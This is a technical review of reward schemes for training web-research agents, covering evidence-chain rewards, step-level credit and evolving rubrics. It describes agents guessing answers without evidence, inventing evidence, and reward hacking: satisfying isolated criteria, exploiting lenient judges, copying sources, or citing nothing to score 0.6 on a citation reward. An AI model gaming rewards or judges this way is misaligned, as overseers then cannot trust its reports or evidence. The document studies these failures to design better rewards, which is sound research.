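One of the training questions starts from a charity that raises money for three health organizations. The clues lead to a city known for its stone buildings, then to its bus depot, a highway and a scenic road along a large river. The question is who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained with GRPO and a 0/1 reward found the road and the answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul but answered without identifying the city, which was Kingston, Ontario. It still earned the full reward because its answer was correct.

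This agent was arguably just being efficient, since the last few clues were enough. The habit does more harm when they aren't. On a BrowseComp question about a spy who helped a journalist research a novel, the same agent never identified the spy. It settled on David Ignatius, cited a page confirming that he is American, and answered "American", but the right answer was "Australian".

Other projects describe similar behaviour. *SOAR* (2026) reports that Search-R1 sometimes fails to find key evidence, invents it and still answers correctly. *SearchAtlas* (2026) found that some right answers came from prior knowledge rather than from anything the agent had retrieved. In *STAMP*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts with no evidence for the hidden parts of a question were still right 18.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for rollouts that had verified a link between entities.

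It is less clear how much outcome-only training adds to the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested their 30B agent on BrowseComp questions with about ten clues each. On average, it resolved 4.5 clues per question, with cited support and a connection to the answer, after SFT and 4.0 after GRPO. Its tool calls also declined late in GRPO training, and Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, saw tool calls fall sharply in their own GRPO run. But the agent connected fewer than half of the clues to its answer with cited support even before reinforcement learning, so GRPO seems to have made an existing problem slightly worse.

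### From a question to a chain of criteria

The training questions come from DeepDive, a dataset that Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) built by following paths through a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and having a language model obscure the names and dates along them. Before training, another model creates the criteria by splitting each question into single-step statements, with placeholders for the entities the agent has to find.

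A shortened version of the cavalry question shows how this works: An officer's report on a great mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin. Which regiment did the unit he commanded change places with in the 1930s? With E1 for the officer, E2 for his unit and E0 for the answer, the criteria could be:

1. E1's report on a mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin.
2. E1 commanded E2.
3. E2 changed places with E0 in the 1930s.

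A judge first reads the agent's final response and extracts the name it gives for each placeholder. The response has to state each name outright, and a criterion is dropped if the response doesn't name all of its entities.

Next, the judge checks whether the cited pages fully support each remaining criterion, with the names the agent gave filled in. The software collects the text that the agent retrieved from those pages, so the agent should earn nothing for citing an address it never saw. The software considers at most 20 addresses, to stop agents from citing pages in bulk.

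Finally, the software starts at the answer, follows shared entities from one supported criterion to the next, and discards any criterion it can't reach. Without this step, an agent could get credit for facts that fit a clue but are unrelated to its answer.

The score r is the number of criteria that pass all three checks, divided by the total number. C-GRPO, the version of GRPO that uses this score, combines it with the 0/1 answer reward a:

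$$R = (1 - \alpha) \cdot a + \alpha \cdot a \cdot \frac{r}{r_{\max}}$$

Here r_max is the highest score in the group, and α is 0.3. Rollouts that have format errors or exceed the token or tool-call limit get 0.

Suppose rollouts A and B both answer "12th Cavalry Regiment". A identifies Colonel Mason and his regiment and cites pages for every step. B guesses the regiment, finds a page on the exchange and never mentions Mason. Rollout C shows the effect of the last check. It names Mason but guesses the answer without naming his unit.

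| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities named besides the answer | Mason, 1st Cavalry | 1st Cavalry | Mason |
| Criteria supported by cited pages | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Criteria connected to the answer | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | none |
| Score r | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0/1 reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C-GRPO reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

### When the shortcut still pays

The difference in reward doesn't necessarily discourage the shortcut. If A and B are the only right answers in a group of eight, A gets an advantage of +1.97 and B gets +1.46, so training still reinforces B's guess, only less strongly. B's advantage becomes negative only if at least six of the other seven rollouts, including A, earn A's reward and any remaining answer is wrong. If B is the only right answer, it gets +2.65, however weak its evidence.

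C-GRPO therefore does little against lucky guesses on the hardest questions. It has more effect on questions the agent usually gets right, including those where a 0/1 reward provides no signal because every answer is right. If all eight answers are right and seven rollouts have complete evidence, the one that took a shortcut gets an advantage of −2.65. Normalization cancels the 0.3 weight here, as it cancels WebDancer's format weight when all answers are wrong.

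### Results

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, 3 billion of them active at a time. They used 832 example rollouts from GLM-4.6 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For reinforcement learning, they used 2,234 questions, with eight rollouts per question and a context limit of 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers and the criteria during training, and GPT-5 graded the test answers. The table gives averages over BrowseComp, its Chinese version, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA, with context limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. E-GRPO is Zhao and colleagues' method of giving partial credit for near misses.

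| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| GRPO, 0/1 reward | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| E-GRPO | 28.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

With the longer context, the GRPO agents did slightly worse than the SFT models they started from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, which work well enough in a short context but leave the agent unable to use a longer one. The C-GRPO agents benefited from the longer context, and their tool calls increased during training after an initial drop.

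The ablations, all on the 4B model at 128k, support the score's design. The average fell from 36.6 to 34.3 without the naming step and to 31.9 without the connection check. Zhang and colleagues report that, without this check, agents learned to find entities that satisfied isolated criteria but were unrelated to the answer. This is the clearest reward hack in the paper, but the evidence they give is the lower scores.

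Adding the evidence bonus to wrong answers too gave the worst result, 27.1, which is below the agent's SFT starting point. When few answers in a group are right, a wrong one with a good evidence score can get a positive advantage. This result seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that partial credit for wrong answers helps. One difference is that they matched names against the true entities behind the question, whereas CaRR accepts any entity that fits the clue, so an agent can earn its bonus for a consistent but wrong chain.

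The weight α matters a good deal. The average was 30.8 with α = 0.1 and 32.4 with α = 0.5. These comparisons use the test benchmarks, so if the team used them to choose α = 0.3, the headline gains are somewhat overstated.

C-GRPO also improved the agent's reports, although the training questions all had short answers. On DeepResearch Bench, the 30B agent scored 37.5 after SFT, 39.3 after GRPO and 42.0 after C-GRPO, with the largest gains over GRPO in insight and comprehensiveness. Zhang and colleagues report only the benchmark's quality scores, not its citation scores, which would have been a more direct test of a reward for citing evidence.

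### Two attempts to repeat the gain

Xu and colleagues (Baidu and Peking University) and Luo and colleagues (Renmin University and Ant Group) both used C-GRPO as a baseline for their own methods. They used the same 30B base model, and Luo and colleagues also used the 4B model, but the training questions were different. All scores below are for a 128k context. The benchmarks differ between studies, so scores are comparable only within a row.

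| Study | Model | GRPO | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 4B | 28.7 | 36.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30B | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| Luo and colleagues | 4B | 27.3 | 28.6 |
| Luo and colleagues | 30B | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | 30B | 24.1 | 23.6 |

The gain is much smaller in one study and absent in the other. Researchers who propose a rival method have little reason to tune the baseline, so these results probably understate what C-GRPO can do. But plain GRPO also did better in their experiments. It raised Xu and colleagues' agent from 15.5 after SFT to 24.1, with no sign of the damage at long context that Zhang and colleagues observed. Some of C-GRPO's original advantage may therefore come from an unusually weak GRPO run. The evidence reward probably helps in some settings, but 6 to 8 points looks too high as a general estimate of the gain.

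### Crediting the search that found the evidence

C-GRPO still gives every step of a rollout the same advantage. In Xu and colleagues' data, 83.5% of the steps in correct rollouts produced no evidence, while 7.0% of the steps in incorrect ones did. Their method, STAMP, traces each supporting page back to the step that first brought it up and adjusts the advantage of that step:

$$A_{\text{step}} = A \cdot (1 + \text{sign}(A) \cdot c)$$

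The credit c is 0.03 for each hidden entity or link the step helped to establish, up to 0.10. If a search finds the only supporting pages for two of these, its advantage rises from +1.29 to +1.37 in a successful rollout and from −0.77 to −0.72 in a failed one. The credit therefore reduces the penalty on useful steps in failed rollouts but never makes their advantage positive.

STAMP added 2.6 points to GRPO and 2.4 to C-GRPO. These gains are large for such a small adjustment, but they depend on the settings. Xu and colleagues tried two other values for the credit and two for the cap, and three of these four runs scored below plain GRPO on BrowseComp. When they replaced the judge with string matching, the BrowseComp score dropped from 20.9 to 15.6, also below GRPO's 18.9, which suggests that a poor evidence check may be worse than none.

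Luo and colleagues go further and give positive credit to useful steps in failed rollouts. Each step is rewarded for the share of required facts it is the first to uncover and, where possible, compared with steps from other rollouts that had already found the same facts. This beat GRPO by an average of 5.0 points for the 4B model and 3.6 for the 30B model, so rewarding evidence in failed rollouts is not always harmful. It may matter that the facts here come from the data behind the question, so a wrong chain earns less. The gains are less certain because Qwen-Flash judged both training and testing.

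### What an agent could still exploit

The model that writes CaRR's criteria works from the blurred question and may write some that no page can support. This is often harmless, because dividing by the group's best score cancels the effect of a criterion that no agent can meet. But if that criterion is the only link between the answer and the rest of the chain, the agent also gets no credit for the criteria that depend on that link. Vague criteria are easier to exploit. For example, many cities are known for their stone buildings, so an agent can get credit for the wrong city if a cited page supports the description and the chain still connects.

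The judge's mistakes can also break the chain. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers and found it right on 97.7% of entities and 95.1% of criteria. At 95.1%, the judge has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake on a question with ten criteria, if the mistakes are independent. Suppose it wrongly rejects A's third criterion in the cavalry example. A's whole chain is then disconnected from the answer, so A's reward falls to 0.7. If no other rollout does better, B's single criterion becomes the best score in the group, and B's reward rises to 1.

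The check covered only ten rollouts, all from the agent before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the agent learned to fool the judge during that training. Xu and colleagues checked 200 rollouts with a different judge and found similar accuracy, but those rollouts also came from an agent trained only with SFT.

For citations, wrongly rejecting a supported claim may be the more common error. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on a long report with planted errors. The judges rejected at least about 86% of each type of altered claim, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the supported claims, depending on the judge. DeepSeek's model wasn't among the judges tested, and a single report full of planted errors may not be typical.

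Weak citations are harder to rule out. CaRR's judge pools the text of all cited pages, so a citation can be attached to the wrong claim without lowering the reward, whereas DR Tulu ties each citation to a claim. CaRR also doesn't check whether a source is reliable. Yang and colleagues found that when pages echoing a claim filled the top search results, agents tended to stop before reaching the primary evidence. The share of rollouts that reached it fell from 53–72% with one echo to 20–31% with eight. Under CaRR, an echo that states the criterion would count as support. Bulk citation doesn't seem to have been a problem, since the C-GRPO agent cited only 4.3 pages on average.

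Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that loose matches can become more common during training. They trained a 7B model on medical and science questions, without search, and had three stronger models recheck the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted. With a weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with a stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges accepted criteria that were only partly met, treated implied claims as stated, or matched the topic instead of the exact claim. CaRR's short criteria and naming rule should limit the first two errors but do less to prevent the third.

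The C-GRPO agent's answer to the spy question contains a loose match of this kind, though Zhang and colleagues present the rollout as an example of rigorous verification. The question describes a spy who blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent found a page saying that an old acquaintance recognized the spy in Shanghai, noted in its reasoning that this differed from the question's description, and cited the page anyway.

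## DR Tulu: rubrics that change during training

DR Tulu rewards whole reports, whereas CaRR rewards evidence only when the final answer matches a reference. A model judge scores each DR Tulu report against a rubric, part of which changes during training. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) released the agent on November 18, 2025, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*. According to rl-research's model card, *DR Tulu 8B*, the final model dates from February 2026.

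Shao and colleagues assume that no fixed list can cover every way a report could be good or bad. A language model that writes criteria from memory may also lack the facts needed to judge a specialized report. They therefore give the model search results before it writes the first criteria, and have it add new ones in response to what the policy produces. They call this Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER).

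The reinforcement learning stage used about 9,000 questions that call for a report. About 5,000 came from queries people had put to search assistants, and the other 4,000 came from an existing dataset that included rubrics.

### Scoring a report

OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini serves as the judge. It reads the final report and gives each criterion k a mark m_k of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how far the report meets it. The score is

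$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k \cdot m_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where w_k is the weight of the criterion. A negative weight turns a criterion into a penalty.

Suppose the task is to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with the help of retrieved documents. With invented criteria and weights, the judge might mark two reports like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
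|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how retrieval reduces factual errors | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Compares two named benchmarks | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Covers agents that search repeatedly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains irrelevant program code | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Report A scores (2 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.875. Report B has better content but scores (2 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.75, because the code lowers its score by 0.25. The denominator leaves out negative weights, so a report that meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty scores 1. A report containing only code would score −0.25.

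The judge has no access to the agent's searches or reasoning, so it can check facts only against the criterion and its own background knowledge. An agent can therefore easily satisfy a criterion such as "discusses benchmarks" with a passing mention or an invented result. Naming the benchmarks in the criterion makes this harder.

Shao and colleagues had a language model classify criteria as specific or vague. It classified only 22% of the criteria written from memory as specific, compared with 56% of those written after a search and 52% of those added during training. Factual accuracy was 94%, 97% and 100%, respectively, so by these measures the criteria written from memory were more often vague than wrong.

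With graded scores, all eight reports in a group rarely tie, so nearly every group produces an update. But DR Tulu divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so if four reports score 0.80 and four score 0.75, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for four right and four wrong short answers.

### How the criteria change

Before training, the software searches the web or a database of scientific papers for the question itself. It passes the top ten results to a language model, which writes the initial criteria. These stay in force throughout training. (Questions from the existing dataset keep their own rubrics as the initial criteria.)

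The instructions ask for at least five essential criteria, each combining several precise requirements. This makes a criterion hard to satisfy in full, but the judge has only one mark between "not met" and "fully met", so a report that meets one of three requirements would probably get the same 0.5 as a report that meets two.

In each training step, the policy writes eight reports on each of 32 questions. For each question, a language model reads all eight rollouts, including their search results, along with the current criteria, and writes new positive and negative criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths or relevant facts that the current rubric doesn't cover, and negative criteria describe common faults. The judge scores the same eight reports on both the old and new criteria, so the new criteria affect that step's update.

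After scoring, the software removes every evolving criterion on which all eight reports got the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps at most five. Identical marks cancel out in the advantage, so removing such a criterion does not change the current update and saves work. With five initial and five evolving criteria per question, the 256 reports in one step already require 2,560 marks.

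The ranking favours criteria that split the group evenly. If the judge gives only 0s and 1s, a criterion that four of eight reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that a single report meets has 0.33. This works somewhat against the method's aim of rewarding new discoveries. If one rollout finds an important study that the other seven missed, a criterion that rewards citing it will count in that step, but it will be among the first dropped if there are more than five criteria.

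The main run went through its data 14.5 times in 4,000 steps, so each question came back about every 275 steps. By then the policy had changed, and criteria kept from the question's previous appearance could be out of date, so most of the adaptation probably comes from the new criteria written each time a question appears.

### The citation and format rewards

Shao and colleagues add three further rewards to the rubric score, each with a small weight. One rewards up to three searches. Another, the format reward, is for using the prescribed tags. It reached its maximum of 1 early in training and had little effect after that.

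The citation reward is

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \cdot F_1 + 0.4 \cdot V$$

V measures whether the citation IDs are valid, meaning they belong to snippets the agent retrieved. F₁ combines citation precision (whether the cited snippets support the claims) with citation recall (whether claims that need a source have one). It differs from the word-overlap F₁ used for short answers.

A report with no citations can still earn a reward under this formula. If the judge decides that none of its claims need a citation, F₁ is 1. V is 0 because there are no IDs to validate, so the report earns 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6. An agent could aim for this score by keeping its claims so general that they seem to need no source.

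The agent probably had little incentive to use the loophole. A report that cites its sources with valid IDs throughout earns 0.6 · F₁ + 0.4, which is more than the 0.6 for citing nothing when F₁ exceeds one third. After SFT, the agent had a citation precision of 65.3% and a recall of 51.6% on one of the test sets, which gives an F₁ of about 0.58 and a reward of about 0.75. It would therefore have lost reward by dropping its citations. The rubric also discourages general claims, because many criteria require specific facts. But a weaker starting model, with an F₁ below one third, could earn more by citing nothing.

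### Copied text and stray code

The opposite strategy is to copy sentences from the sources and cite them, which brings the citation reward close to 1. This is also the safest way to avoid a judge's mistakes. The judges that Leung and colleagues tested often rejected supported claims, but a judge is less likely to reject a sentence copied word for word from its source.

Shao and colleagues give this copying as an example of what negative criteria can catch. Their other example is a report that puts its rubric points in one overlong paragraph and then adds many irrelevant statements with citations. The added statements can raise precision, the share of cited claims that the sources support. If the sources support six of ten cited claims, precision is 60%, and adding ten irrelevant but well-supported statements raises it to 80%. Shao and colleagues do not report how often either behaviour occurred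 in the main run.

The agent may have learned at least a mild form of copying from GPT-5's SFT examples, before reinforcement learning, though the evidence is only two samples. One published SFT example, a GPT-5 rollout on artificial intelligence in education, contains a 40-word cited passage that matches the retrieved snippet exactly, apart from one dropped abbreviation. The copied sentence appears between citation tags, after a paraphrase of the same point. A sample report from the trained agent, on a disease-causing gene variant, similarly follows statements with cited restatements of the same fact.

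If so, evolving criteria are unlikely to remove it. A negative criterion can suppress a habit only while some rollouts don't show it. When all eight reports copy their sources, they all get the same score on a criterion against copying, and the software drops that criterion.

The stray code comes from a separate experiment in which the only task was to write a survey paper about RAG. In some rollouts, the model answered with a Python program. In the published sample, it seems to have taken "survey" to mean a questionnaire, and its program loads a table of survey responses, removes duplicates and looks for similar answers. The static rubric, written from memory, had no criterion against this. The evolving rubrics gained criteria that penalized irrelevant code, and fewer responses contained code as training went on.

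This shows that the mechanism can work under favourable conditions. With only one question, the rubric generator receives the same task at every step, instead of about every 275 steps as in the main run. The code may not have been a reward hack. Shao and colleagues describe it as a previously reported artifact of Qwen models, and they show only that the static rubric failed to discourage it, not that it raised the reward.

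The finished agent shows no obvious sign of padding. At step 1,900, its reports on scientific questions averaged about 1,900 tokens and 36 citations, compared with about 2,100 tokens for Tongyi DeepResearch and about 6,400 for OpenAI's research agent. Length is an indirect measure of padding, though, and can't reveal copying.

### How much the agent improved

The team tested DR Tulu on four benchmarks for long answers: ScholarQA-CS2 (summaries of scientific literature), ResearchQA (research questions from many fields), HealthBench (questions about health), and DeepResearch Bench.

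| | After SFT | Step 1,900 | Step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 72.3 | 86.8 | 88.3 |
| of which citation precision | 65.3 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| of which citation recall | 51.6 | 73.7 | 71.6 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 50.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 43.4 | 45.4 |
| Average of the four | 54.5 | 63.7 | 65.6 |

Shao and colleagues give the average after supervised fine-tuning as 53.9, but the four scores they list average 54.5. Measured from 54.5, the gain from reinforcement learning is about 11 points. Most of that gain came in the first 1,900 steps, which took 9,700 GPU-hours. The remaining 2,100 steps took about 17,300 GPU-hours and added 1.9 points.

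Better citations explain part of the gain. The ScholarQA-CS2 score is the average of four measures, two of which concern citations. Those two account for 11.3 of the 16 points gained on that benchmark, and so for 2.8 of the 11 points gained on average across the four benchmarks. Scores on the other three benchmarks rose by 6.4 to 14.7 points.

Citation scoring also affects comparisons with other agents. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no citations in these tests, so it couldn't score more than 50 on ScholarQA-CS2. It scored 46.5 there and 50.0 on average. Without the citation measures, its average rises to 61.6, compared with 58.0 for DR Tulu after SFT and 67.4 after reinforcement learning. DR Tulu's lead then shrinks from almost 16 points to about 6. Counting citations is reasonable because they are valuable to readers, but the smaller lead is a better estimate of how much the reports differ in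 content. On content, DR Tulu overtook Tongyi DeepResearch only after reinforcement learning.

On DeepResearch Bench, the agent improved most in depth (by 9.2 points) and comprehensiveness (by 7.9). It improved less in following instructions (3.9) and readability (2.9). This fits the reward, which lists what a good report must contain and so mainly encourages the agent to include more of those things.

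Training on reports also had mixed effects on the agent's short answers. On WebWalker, a benchmark that requires moving through websites, its score rose from 31.9 after SFT to 39.0. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it rose from 75.5 to 80.1 by step 1,000 but fell to 75.9 by the end, according to rl-research's model card. Longer training on reports may have reduced the agent's skill with simple questions.

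### Comparing the rubrics

Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of static rubric by training the same early SFT model with each for 500 steps. With the general rubric, the judge uses a single prompt for all questions and rates comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factuality and coherence. The closed-book rubrics are specific to each question, but the model writes them without searching. The search-based rubrics are DR Tulu's initial criteria without the evolving ones. The November 2025 version of the paper breaks the scores down by benchmark, while the ICML version has slightly different averages.

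| Rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average, 2025 | Average, ICML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 69.6 | 39.4 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 34.1 | 53.9 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 |

The order is the same in both versions, and it supports the use of search. The general rubric lowered the average by 1.1 points in the 2025 figures but left it practically unchanged in the ICML figures, although the ICML text still describes a decline.

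The separate scores are less encouraging than the averages. All three rubrics raised ScholarQA-CS2 by 7 to 10 points but lowered the average of the other three benchmarks. That average fell by 3.8 points with the general rubric, 3.0 with the closed-book rubrics and 0.8 with the search-based rubrics. All three runs used only scientific questions, and the team's ablations kept the citation reward on for the first 650 steps. ScholarQA-CS2 tests scientific literature and citations, so the shared gain there may have little to do with the rubric. At this stage, the search-based rubrics were better mainly because they lowered the other benchmarks' average less.

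However, these runs were short. Some scores that looked flat at first, including those on DeepResearch Bench, improved when the team trained longer. The main run also used a wider range of questions.

The team also tested the evolving criteria by training another early SFT model for 650 steps, once with search-based rubrics alone and once with evolving criteria added. Adding the evolving criteria raised the average score from 57.3 to 58.2. Scores rose by 1.7 points on ScholarQA-CS2, 1.2 on DeepResearch Bench and 0.9 on ResearchQA, but fell by 0.4 on HealthBench. The ICML version of the paper reports a benefit of up to 2 points.

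Some of these differences could be due to chance. When the team had GPT-4.1 answer the HealthBench questions twice with the same tools, the two scores for each question differed by 17.1 points on average. If DR Tulu's reports vary as much, the average scores from two tests of the same agent on 1,000 questions would typically differ by about 0.7 points. ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench have only 100 questions each, so their scores are probably less stable. Scores would also vary between training runs. Evolving criteria probably help a little, but there is stronger evidence for searching before writing the rubric than for changing it afterwards.

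Shao and colleagues expect the benefit to grow with longer training, as the policy finds facts that the initial criteria don't cover. That is plausible, but the main run can't confirm it because no run of similar length used a static rubric.

The choice of judge mattered about as much as the evolving criteria. An agent trained with Qwen3-8B as the judge finished 1.3 points behind one trained with GPT-4.1-mini, a modest loss for a judge that a research group can run on its own hardware. The gap might grow in a longer run, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge wrongly accepted more and more criteria as training continued.

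### Turning the citation reward off

Checking citations requires many calls to the judge, which slowed training considerably. After 650 steps, the citation reward had levelled off, and the team turned it off. To test this decision, they continued training from that point to step 1,300, both with and without the reward.

| | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
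|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With citation reward | 86.4 | 42.7 | 71.0 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without citation reward | 86.7 | 44.7 | 71.9 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The agent trained without the citation reward did just as well, even on the benchmark that measures citations. Shao and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from the rubric rather than the citation reward.

That seems right for the 650 steps they tested. But the main run continued without the citation reward for much longer, and the citations eventually got worse. The team turned the reward back on at step 3,350 and kept it on until the run ended at step 4,000.

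The two findings are compatible if the agent forgets slowly. By step 1,900, it had trained for 1,250 steps without the reward, and its citation precision was still 88.6%. The decline must have become serious later, so the comparison up to step 1,300 was too short to show it. After the reward returned, precision ended slightly above its earlier level, at 90.5%, and recall slightly below, at 71.6%.

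The test also started too late to show whether the agent needed the citation reward to learn good citations, because both branches had already trained with it for 650 steps. In the separate test of evolving criteria, the ScholarQA-CS2 score had risen from 76.1 to 84.9 by step 650, close to the level of both branches at step 1,300. A run without the citation reward from the beginning would be more informative.

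One would expect a gradual decline from the remaining reward, because the rubric judge receives only the report and can't check whether a cited snippet supports a claim. The model that writes the evolving criteria does receive the search results and could add a penalty for bad citations, but this evidently didn't prevent the decline. For 2,700 steps, no other part of the reward compared the claims with their sources. Turning the citation reward on at intervals might have kept most of the savings without the decline.

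### When a higher reward means a worse agent

Shao and colleagues warn that the models with the highest training reward were not always the best in the final tests. In their clearest example, a run that started directly from Qwen3-8B, without SFT, reached a higher reward than the run that started from the SFT model. But it did much worse on the benchmarks and made far more tool calls.

They suggest several reasons. The benchmarks use different rubrics from those in training, and experts wrote the ones for HealthBench. The benchmarks also use different judges, mostly larger models from OpenAI and Google, so the policy may have learned features that raise its scores from GPT-4.1-mini but not from other judges. The starting model may matter too. If all eight reports are poor, the judge may distinguish them by superficial features, which training then reinforces.

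With evolving criteria, a score of 0.7 in one run may not mean the same as 0.7 in another. The rubric generator writes these criteria by comparing reports from the same policy, so two policies face different criteria even on the same question. The team also plotted the reward from the initial criteria alone, which is easier to compare across runs because those criteria stay the same.

Even within the main run, the reward was not a perfectly steady measure. It jumped sharply around step 2,000, after the team restarted the training software. The paper doesn't give a cause, but the restart may have emptied the store of evolving criteria, which are harder to satisfy than the initial ones because the software keeps only those that some reports fail.

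Among runs from the same starting model, a higher reward usually went with better test scores. The training reward is therefore useful for tracking one agent's progress, but a poor basis for choosing between agents that started from different models.

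## Step-DeepResearch, DeepRubric, RubricEM and ArenaRL: other rewards for reports

DR Tulu starts from existing questions and has a language model write criteria for them before and during training. Step-DeepResearch and DeepRubric write the criteria first and derive the question from them. RubricEM applies criteria to the agent's planning and searching as well as to the finished report. A group at Tencent and Fudan University trains a model to write criteria that agree with human preferences. ArenaRL ranks the rollouts against each other instead of giving them absolute scores.

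### Criteria before questions

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent from the Chinese company StepFun. To make a training example, a strong language model invents a research task and writes weighted criteria for it, each labeled as an explicit requirement, an implicit requirement or a flaw to penalize. The model then writes the user's request from the criteria and labels them all again. If a label changes, the software discards the example. This would happen if "compares the costs" was first labeled explicit but the finished request never mentioned costs, because the second label would be "implicit". A separate judge also checks that the task, the criteria and the request fit together.

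In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tie the criteria to documents. Their software picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. DeepSeek-V3.2 splits it into subquestions, splits those again, and keeps only those it finds supporting passages for. The resulting "evidence tree" ends in about 39 narrow subquestions on average. The model selects about five of them, merges them into one research question and writes about seven criteria. Of these, 58% are factual and come with supporting passages. The rest concern reasoning, such as whether the report draws a comparison.

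For example, a tree on heat pumps might end in subquestions on efficiency in cold weather, installation costs and refrigerant leaks. If the model selects only the first two, neither the question nor the criteria will cover leaks, so a report can't lose marks for omitting them.

Questions and criteria often didn't match, even though they came from a shared tree. GPT-5.1 checked the 9,838 examples, revised 91.5%, dropped 7.9% and left 0.6% unchanged. This mismatch was the main reason for 56% of the revisions, which is about half of all the examples.

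Zhu and colleagues tested the value of the tree by training the same 8B model for 75 steps with different criteria, keeping the questions fixed. The scores are averages over ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench. The model scored 60.8 before training.

| Source of the criteria | Average |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
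| Evidence tree, unrevised | 65.6 |
| Question alone | 64.8 |
| Question and search results | 63.3 |

The tree seems to help, although the unrevised version is only 0.8 points ahead of criteria written from the question alone. Searching before writing the criteria gave the worst result here, whereas in DR Tulu it gave the best of the three static rubrics. The differences in both comparisons are small and the training questions differ, so the case for searching first is weaker than DR Tulu's results alone suggested.

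Zhu and colleagues also tested the criteria without training. They changed three to five facts, such as names or dates, in each of 750 reports. A judge using the tree's criteria preferred the original to the altered report in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for search-based criteria. The test somewhat favours the tree because the reports came from the agent trained on such criteria. They probably discuss the facts those criteria cover, so an altered fact is more likely to affect a mark.

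The full reward is

$$R = 0.5 \cdot R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2 \cdot R_{\text{format}} + 0.2 \cdot R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1 \cdot R_{\text{search}}$$

After SFT on 200 examples and 140 steps of GRPO on local document collections, the agent averaged 68.3 on the three benchmarks. DR Tulu, trained from the same base model, averaged 68.2 at step 1,900, after about 13 times as many GPU-hours. In a blind comparison of 30 pairs of reports, human evaluators preferred DeepRubric's in 12 and DR Tulu's in 8, with 10 ties. On factual support, they favored DeepRubric 15 to 7, with 8 ties. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 about 13% of the time, so the human evidence is only suggestive.

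The citation reward may encourage copying because the judge's instructions for a fully supported claim include the line "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical." A faithful paraphrase could earn less than a copied sentence. DR Tulu can add a negative criterion against copying, but DeepRubric can't use one because its revision step removes criteria with negative weights.

### Strict marks and stacked facts

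StepFun first graded each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). It dropped the middle grade because strong models agreed less with each other and with human experts about it. A partly met requirement now scores 0, and a partly present flaw counts as fully present.

On ten equally weighted requirements, a report that partly met all ten earned 5 marks under the old rule, the same as a report that fully met only five. Under the strict rule, the first report earns 0 and the second still earns 5, so the agent is no longer rewarded for shallow coverage. But it also gets no credit for improving a poor section to a mediocre one, and if the judge mistakes a partly met requirement for a fully met one, the score is off by a whole mark instead of half. DeepRubric uses a finer scale, with integer marks from 0 to 4. Neither project compares agents trained with coarser and finer marks.

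Having a large model check dozens of criteria for every report would have been too expensive, so StepFun trained its own judge to reproduce a strong model's marks and explanations. The agent learns from these marks through PPO. With the team's settings, each token's advantage is

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

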